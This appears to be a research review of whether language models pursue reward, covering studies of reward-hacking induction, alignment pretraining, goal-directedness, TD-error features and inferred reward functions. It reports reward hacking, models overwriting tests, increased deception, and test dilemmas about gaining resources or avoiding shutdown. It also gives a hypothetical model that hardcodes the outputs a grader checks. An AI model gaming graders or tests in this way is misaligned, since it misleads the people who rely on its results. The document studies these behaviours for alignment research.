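The table below shows results immediately after the document stage, as percentages of responses. XL was the largest model in an internal series, and Haiku was a separate, smaller model. "Reward reasoning" means that the model's written reasoning referred to maximising reward.

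| Model and measure | Before | After documents for hacking | After documents against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL, reward reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reward reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

No training stage had rewarded hacking yet, so the documents caused the increase. One of the models did not hack more after training on documents about hacking. The test also counted some fairly mild behaviour, such as writing pretentiously about art when the request encouraged it. More serious cases were rare. After the formatting stage, Haiku models trained on documents favouring hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming problems, compared with 0.02% for models without document training.

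Realistic further training removed most of the effect. Test overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero under every method, and the increase in deception disappeared under all but one. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues also took models that no longer focused much on reward and trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward much more often. The documents had apparently changed what the models learned from later rewards.

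The experiment does not establish that the models pursued reward. The documents described Claude's behaviour as well as its motives, so a text predictor could have learned to write like this fictional Claude. The documents against hacking made XL reason more about reward and hack less. A model pursuing reward could do this if it had learned from the documents that honest work earns the most reward, but so could a model imitating a character who believes this. A stronger test would describe only what earns reward and leave the model to work out how to behave.

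In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI behaviour to the training data from the start of pretraining. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. In two versions, artificial documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Each test question described a dilemma for an AI system and offered a good action and a bad one, which would, for example, help the system gain resources or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action, in per cent. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not the second.

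| Training data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The difference between the first and last rows is large. These are base models, so a reward training stage can't explain the difference, though other language models, many of them trained with rewards, wrote the added documents. The effect also extended to situations the documents didn't cover, while the effect of stories about badly behaved AI did not.

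All four models then went through the same instruction tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a description's effect on a base model can reverse after further training.

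Tice and colleagues mainly tested choices between two written options, which may not predict what a model does over a long task. Their documents also described actions more than rewards, so the results are better evidence that models learn from described behaviour than that they pursue a described goal.

### Asking for an expert

If language models estimate the skill of a text's author, telling a model that it is an expert might improve its answers. The chess model Maia-2 plays better when its input contains a higher rating, but it was trained on moves labelled with the players' actual ratings. Ordinary text is not labelled this reliably, since people who call themselves experts are sometimes wrong.

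*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes measuring the effect of an expert role by subtracting the model's performance without any role from its performance with a relevant one. A prompt such as "you are an expert in mathematics" should at least not lower performance. The paper also argues that, ideally, a model would do its best without such a prompt.

Studies of giving models roles have had mixed results. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites research suggesting that roles can improve reasoning and help a model adapt to a specialist field. But it also cites a study in which roles in the system prompt (the standing instructions to a chat model) did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. Research on demographic roles has found that results depend heavily on the exact wording and the method of evaluation.

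These findings are weak evidence against skill estimation in base models. A chat model's training already favours knowledgeable answers, so the word "expert" may add little. Also, no prompt can supply a fact that the model never learned. A better test would give a base model the same unfinished text with different signs of the author's skill.

### How fully models pursue a stated goal

A model may understand a goal and have the ability to reach it, yet still make a poor attempt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this shortfall separately from a lack of ability. For a model with policy $\pi$ and ability $c$, they define goal-directedness as

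$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R$ is the return, $\pi_0$ acts at random and $\pi_c$ ranges over all policies with the same ability. Suppose the goal is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 17.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$.

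In the experiments, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of around 10%. The model could measure a block any number of times. To estimate its ability, the researchers first asked it only to find the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would build towers if it measured every block equally carefully.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, and one reading, 11.32 cm, was more than any block's true height. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop in measurements.

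None of the models was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measurement, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. Several models reached the maximum on a task where they knew the heights and only had to arrange the blocks. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model as well as the task.

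Everitt and colleagues also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort by telling it to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. The model's behaviour therefore depended on how strongly the prompt stated the goal, much as a Decision Transformer's can depend on a target return. But even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

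A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that earlier training may have favoured short answers or quick completion, which conflict with repeated measurement. Their method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. They tested eight models in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

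In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could be distracted from a stated goal. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

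Only about 3% of moves were wasted, so the model mostly followed the stated goal. Its tendency to move toward the key may come from games and stories in its training data, where a key usually has a purpose. A policy that maximised the stated goal would ignore the key once the door was gone.

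## Recovering value signals and reward functions from language models

GPT-OSS-20B's detours towards a useless key show how hard it can be to work out a model's goal from its behaviour. Researchers have tried more direct methods. Some search a model's activations for quantities that reinforcement learning programs compute, such as estimates of future reward. Others use the probabilities a model gives its outputs to calculate a reward function that would make those outputs optimal.

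### Temporal-difference errors

Many reinforcement learning programs learn a value function $Q(s,a)$. After each step, they compare its estimate with a better-informed one, which combines the reward that just arrived with the value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta.$$

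Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict text. Their first task is a game with two successive choices between left and right. In the first choice, left leads to an apple and right to an orange, and neither earns points. The second choice earns points and ends the episode.

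Suppose a program estimates the value of going right at 4 and the value of picking left at the orange, which is its best option there, at 5. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The program goes right, reaches the orange and receives no points. The TD error is $0 + 0.99 \times 5 - 4 = 0.95$, so the value of going right rises to 4.095. This error is positive even though the program received no points, because the discounted value of its best option at the orange, 4.95, is higher than its estimate of 4 for going right. The program then picks left and gets 6 points. No further reward can follow, so the TD error is $6 - 5 = 1$ and the value of picking left rises to 5.1.

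### Three tasks for Llama 3 70B

In the two-choice game, Demircan and colleagues told Llama in the prompt that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent and should collect as many points as possible, and included a written record of all earlier episodes. They ran the game 100 times, with 30 episodes per run, and chose the actions at random in the first seven episodes. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best route. The version with 8 billion parameters performed roughly at chance.

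The researchers then fitted three simple learners to Llama's choices, measuring the fit by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A learner that uses TD errors scored 2,729. A short-sighted version with $\gamma = 0$, which has no basis for preferring either fruit, scored 2,864, and a rule that repeats frequent choices scored 5,745, worse than chance. The gap between the first two is strong statistical evidence that later points influenced Llama's first choice, but it is less than 0.03 nats per choice, so the short-sighted learner predicted most choices nearly as well.

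In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of another program, which was learning to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid. The program received a reward of −1 for each move, except the move that reached the goal, which earned +1. Llama's predictions were better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones. Deleting the rewards also made the predictions worse in later trials, while swapping their signs had a smaller effect. After a swap, the goal is still the only square with a different reward, so a predictor can use the number to identify the goal without treating it as good or bad.

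In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk among 15 points, arranged in three tightly connected groups. Each point has four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy is 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

### Finding the signal and removing it

Each of Llama's 80 transformer blocks passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. A single number in this list often takes part in representing several unrelated things. To separate them, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the list as a combination of a few active features. For an activation vector $h$, its reconstruction $\tilde h$ and the list of features $z$, the loss is

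$$\|h - \tilde h\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z\|_1^2.$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task, then compared every feature with the TD errors of a conventional learner.

In the two-choice game, the feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the results of going left and right partway through a run, as a TD error would. The match is loose, since this correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation. It was also the best of many candidates, which tends to make a match look closer than it is.

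The interventions provide stronger evidence. Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn significantly fewer points and behave less like a TD learner. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same block did not make it behave less like a TD learner. Forcing the TD feature to −10 also weakened the match between later features and both the values and the TD errors. In the grid, zeroing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 clearly reduced Llama's accuracy, while zeroing poorly matched features in the same blocks had little effect.

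These results show that the features have a causal role in the tasks, but not that Llama uses them to update values as the formula describes. The control feature, which had the lowest correlation, may have been irrelevant to the game, so a better control would be a feature that matters to the game for another reason. A more specific test would be to raise the TD feature after one choice and measure whether Llama then makes that choice more often.

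The random walk makes it harder to interpret these features as reward signals. TD learning can also estimate how often each place will come up in the future, by replacing the reward with a record of the place just visited. Llama had features that matched this kind of TD error, with an average best correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise. Zeroing the best-matching feature in block 64 reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A TD-like signal can therefore help a model predict a sequence in which nothing is rewarded. In the grid, it helped Llama predict someone else's choices. Llama itself tried to earn points only in the two-choice game, where the prompt had told it to.

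Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders work only for the task they were trained on, that they studied a single model family, and that the match with TD learning is imperfect.

### Value neurons in reasoning models

More recent research has looked for value signals during ordinary problem solving. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly. They trained a small network to estimate this value from a model's activations, then removed most of the network's inputs. It predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the activations as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons".

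They also describe neurons in the model that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next, and call them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. If a model would finish correctly 40% of the time before a paragraph and 90% of the time after it, the temporal-difference (TD) error is about 0.5. In the examples shown, one such neuron's activity peaked at a key step in a solution and dipped at a logical mistake, though these findings are correlations.

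Xu and colleagues also intervened on the value neurons. They zeroed 1% of the activations in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo and measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 75.2% before the intervention. The table gives averages over four layers.

| Activations set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
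| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 65.8% |

Zeroing value neurons in one layer also reduced scores on two other reasoning tests but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. The researchers suggest the neurons may be specific to reward. However, a mathematical solution can take hundreds of words and a factual answer only a few, so the same damage at each token has more chances to ruin the solution.

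A model could also fail because the zeroed activations were unusually large and many later calculations depended on them. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and call their causal evidence preliminary. The experiment shows that these neurons are necessary for something important, but not whether that is estimating success.

The choice of model also limits the result, because this version of Qwen had already been trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and several of the other models tested were chat models. Two reward-trained models derived from the same base model had overlapping value neurons, which could mean that the base model already had them. Running the same search on the base model would show whether it did.

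Work on reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, gives a further reason for caution about correlations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked the parts of such networks by how much each appears to add to the final score, and again by the measured effect of changing each part. Perfect agreement between the two rankings would give a correlation of 1, but the correlation averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Even in a network trained only to output a reward, the parts that appear to contribute most may not be the ones that affect the output most when changed.

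### The claim that every language model contains a reward function

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that a simple formula extracts it.

The derivation uses entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, where the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. With $\alpha$ for the size of the bonus, the best policy chooses actions with probability

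$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a')}{\alpha}\right).$$

A language model chooses tokens by the same rule. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. We can therefore read the logits as $Q$-values.

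Li and colleagues connect this to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the $Q$-values under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. For each recorded action, it maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a')}{\alpha}\right) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of next-token prediction, apart from the constant $\alpha$, so a model that has learned to predict the text has also solved this inverse problem. The last step recovers the reward for a token by subtracting the value of the next state from the token's $Q$-value:

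$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

When we add up the rewards for a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\alpha$ times the log of the answer's probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Ranking answers to the same prompt by their endogenous reward is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

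### Any policy is optimal for some reward

The algebra is correct, but it works for any policy whatsoever. Set $\alpha = 1$ and define the reward as $r = \log \pi$. The value of every state is then $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$. If another policy $\pi'$ tries to maximise this reward plus the entropy bonus, it achieves at each step

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi'(a \mid s)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

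A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only if the two policies are the same, so the original policy is the best possible one for its own log-probabilities.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The rewards are −0.105 for "yes" and −2.303 for "no". With the entropy bonus included, the model's own mixture scores exactly 0, always answering "yes" scores −0.105, and choosing by a fair coin toss scores −0.511.

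We could construct a reward in the same way for a loaded die, and its rolls would be optimal for a reward that favours sixes plus a bonus for varied outcomes. A chess player who loses every game is also optimal under a reward built this way. Since all values are 0, a winning position has the same value as a hopeless one. We therefore can't learn anything specific about language models from the existence of such a reward, including whether one of them wants anything.

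### Why the reward still works on benchmarks

The probability of an answer can still be a useful guide to its quality if the model learned from mostly good answers. Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, where a scoring method must pick the better of two answers. They computed the reward with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with reward models trained on human preferences and with a "generative verifier", which uses the probability that the same chat model outputs "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

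| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches the best trained reward model on average, but its advantage comes entirely from chat. On maths and code, where guessing would score 50%, it does worse than both trained models in the table. Using a chat model also weakens the claim about text prediction, because later training may have taught Qwen which answers people prefer.

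The reward also changes with the prompt. The model agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time when Li and colleagues told it to judge as an academic, compared with 30.4% when they told it to judge from the viewpoint of entertainment. This flexibility could be useful, but it is more consistent with a model that imitates different judges than with one that has a single fixed reward.

They also prove that training on the reward can help. Imitation errors accumulate over a long answer, because one bad token leads to unfamiliar text where further errors are more likely. For an answer of $H$ tokens with an error of up to $\varepsilon$ per token, the upper bound on the loss in quality grows with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the model trained by imitation and with $H\varepsilon$ after reinforcement learning. With 100 tokens and an error of 0.001, the bounds are 10 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.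 These are worst-case bounds, so they don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will improve any particular model.

The proof also assumes that whoever wrote the training text chose optimally for the true reward, apart from some deliberate variety. For a collection of mediocre chess games, the "true reward" would have to make mediocre chess optimal.

Reinforcement learning on this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the paper's example, the original model's answer turned into nonsense partway through, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. A policy that fully maximised the reward, without an entropy bonus, would always write its most probable answer. The gain may therefore come from the same effect as low temperature in the chess experiments, where favouring the most common move removed scattered mistakes. Sampling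 the original model at lower temperatures would test this.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers have known since the early work on inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward function. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal because all policies earn the same return.

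Less trivial rewards are also interchangeable. The delivery robot from the earlier examples earns 1, 0 and 2 points. If we also give it 5 points for arriving at the bridge and deduct 5 for leaving, the rewards become 6, −5 and 2, but the total is still 3. The change never affects which route is best, as long as every route that enters the bridge also leaves it. The terms $V(s) - V(s')$ in the endogenous reward have the same structure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of data, including behaviour and comparisons between episodes.

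The problem gets worse if the agent may make mistakes. A chess player who gives away a queen may be a bad player who wants to win, a good player who wants to lose, or someone who wants to make exactly those moves and carries them out perfectly. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this. Explanations of the third kind are about as simple as any other complete account of the behaviour, because they need little beyond the policy itself. To identify what the player wants, we need assumptions about how people play when they are trying to win.

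### A claim of uniqueness

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, nevertheless claim that the reward recovered from a language model is unique. They accept that two rewards can differ by terms like those for the bridge and still give the same policy. But they argue that a language model has to convert its logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and that this requirement fixes the otherwise arbitrary terms.

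Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11, because the softmax cancels any constant added to every logit. But the second pair raises the state's value $V$ by 10, which lowers the reward for the token that led to the state by 10. The reward for any token chosen there rises by 10. Both pairs predict the text equally well, so the text provides no basis for preferring either reward.

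Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe their reward more precisely as the unique one of "minimal norm", which roughly means the smallest one that fits. Researchers could always choose the smallest reward, but because that rule would be their own choice, its result would not be a discovery about the model. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also concede that a reward based on probability does not account for logic. Their method therefore samples several solutions and keeps only those whose final answers pass a check, which brings in outside information about what is correct.

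Changing the training is another way to narrow the choice. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the inverse method behind the endogenous reward as next-token prediction with an added temporal-difference term. This term links the model's scores at successive tokens, which ordinary prediction leaves free to shift. Rewards extracted from a model trained this way may be more robust, but they aren't evidence of what ordinary text prediction produces.

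### Recovering a known training goal

If a model has been trained with reinforcement learning, researchers can check the reward they infer against the one used in training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with a reward for avoiding toxic language, then treated this reward as unknown and fitted a new one, which had to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin.

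The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward classified only half of them correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table shows the percentage probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

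| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Original reward | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| Recovered reward | 6.2 | 22.3 |
| Reward recovered after poor training | 16.5 | 23.6 |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original. However, the researchers knew the training concerned toxicity and fitted the reward to sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. An auditor who did not know the training goal would first have to guess which property to sort by.

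Even with this help, the reward was not unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave large penalties for toxic sentences, while others gave large bonuses for harmless ones. They see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations of what the training favoured. But a new model could behave differently depending on which reward it was trained with. For example, a large bonus for harmless text might encourage bland answers, while a large penalty for toxic text might encourage a model to give no answer.

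### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

A reward can also be built into a model's probabilities on purpose. An implicit reward model learns from pairs of better and worse answers and scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ a constant. An explicit reward model can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs, but it calculates the score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models often judge new answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain this.

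One possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has the harder task of learning to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking a route is much easier than finding one. Their implicit reward model, based on Pythia-1B, never produced a correct route, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%.

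A model can contain an accurate measure of success that has almost no effect on what it produces, because the score depends on how much training changes a route's probability. If training doubles the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves the probabilities of incorrect routes unchanged, the score ranks the correct route higher, but the model will almost never write it.

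Razin and colleagues instead attribute the poor performance to the implicit reward's dependence on wording. To raise an answer's implicit reward, training has to make its particular tokens more probable. This may not raise the reward of an answer with the same meaning in different words, and can even lower it. If "The total is seven" is the better answer in a training pair, the reward for "Altogether there are 7" may not rise. An explicit reward model is less affected, because the network's internal representations of the two sentences may be similar.

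In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit versions did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They were also often less accurate on new answers of the kind they had trained on. The researchers attribute both results to the implicit versions' reliance on wording. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit versions did as well as the explicit ones, or better.

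These models had learned from preferences, whereas the endogenous reward uses the probability of an answer directly. That probability depends even more obviously on wording, because each additional token lowers it. A correct explanation of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of about −35. A wrong answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a log-probability of about −8, so it would get the higher reward.

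### When a reward says something about a model

A reward function is informative about a model if it is much simpler than the model's policy and still predicts what the model does. Suppose an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with one goal square always makes the same move from a given square. Specifying its policy as one of four moves for each of the other 24 squares takes 48 bits, while naming the goal square takes fewer than 5. If the agent takes a shortest path from every square, the goal and that assumption explain almost the whole policy.

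The next test is whether we can still predict the agent's behaviour when the situation changes. If we build a wall across the grid, we can predict from the goal that the agent will walk around it, while the old list of moves leads into the wall. A reward of $\log \pi$ fails both tests, because writing it down requires the entire policy, and we can't use it to predict behaviour in the walled grid until we have observed the policy there.

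Simplicity and predictive accuracy may not settle which description of an agent is right. An agent that seeks the goal and one that hates the goal but always does the opposite of what it wants would behave identically in every grid. Both descriptions predict behaviour equally well, so to find out which one matches the calculation inside the agent, we have to intervene on that calculation. If a model stores the position of its goal, changing that stored position should send it to a different square by a sensible route. Making it walk badly would not be enough evidence, since almost any damage could do that.

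The existing evidence meets these requirements only in part. The short description "reach the goal square" predicted most of GPT-OSS-20B's moves even after the researchers removed the locked door, but not its trips to the key. Removing Llama's TD features changed its behaviour, but nobody has used them to redirect it towards a chosen reward. The flipped-reward experiments with Python programs also tested prediction, and most of the improvement did not follow the rewards.

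A separate reward function can also help an engineer choose between a model's answers even if the function doesn't describe a goal of the model or match anything the model represents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, presents reward models as tools for filtering out weak answers and improving the rest.

### Models that reason about their graders

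After reinforcement learning, a description of reward can refer to an actual reward from the model's training. A program or another model calculated that reward, and every update depended on it. Working out how the grader operates can also help the model score higher, so training can favour such reasoning. In pure text prediction, reasoning about a grader lowers the loss only where the text calls for it, as in a story about a student who guesses what the examiner wants.

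Suppose a model has to write a sorting program and notes in its written reasoning that the grader checks only ten lists. It then writes a program that stores the ten correct results instead of sorting anything. A reward for "passing the grader's checks" describes this behaviour much better than a reward for "sorting correctly". The description is short and testable. If researchers tell the model that the grader will use new lists, the model should write a real sorting program, even though the user's request hasn't changed.

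Written reasoning of this kind does not prove that the model pursues reward. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, fictional documents alone made models mention reward more often, before any training stage had rewarded hacking. A reward-trained model may also repeat phrases about graders because they accompanied high scores in training, even where they don't affect its choices. Researchers can check for this by changing what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task fixed, and by running the same test on the base model. If only the reward-trained version changes its work to suit each new grader, reinforcement learning probably caused the behaviour.
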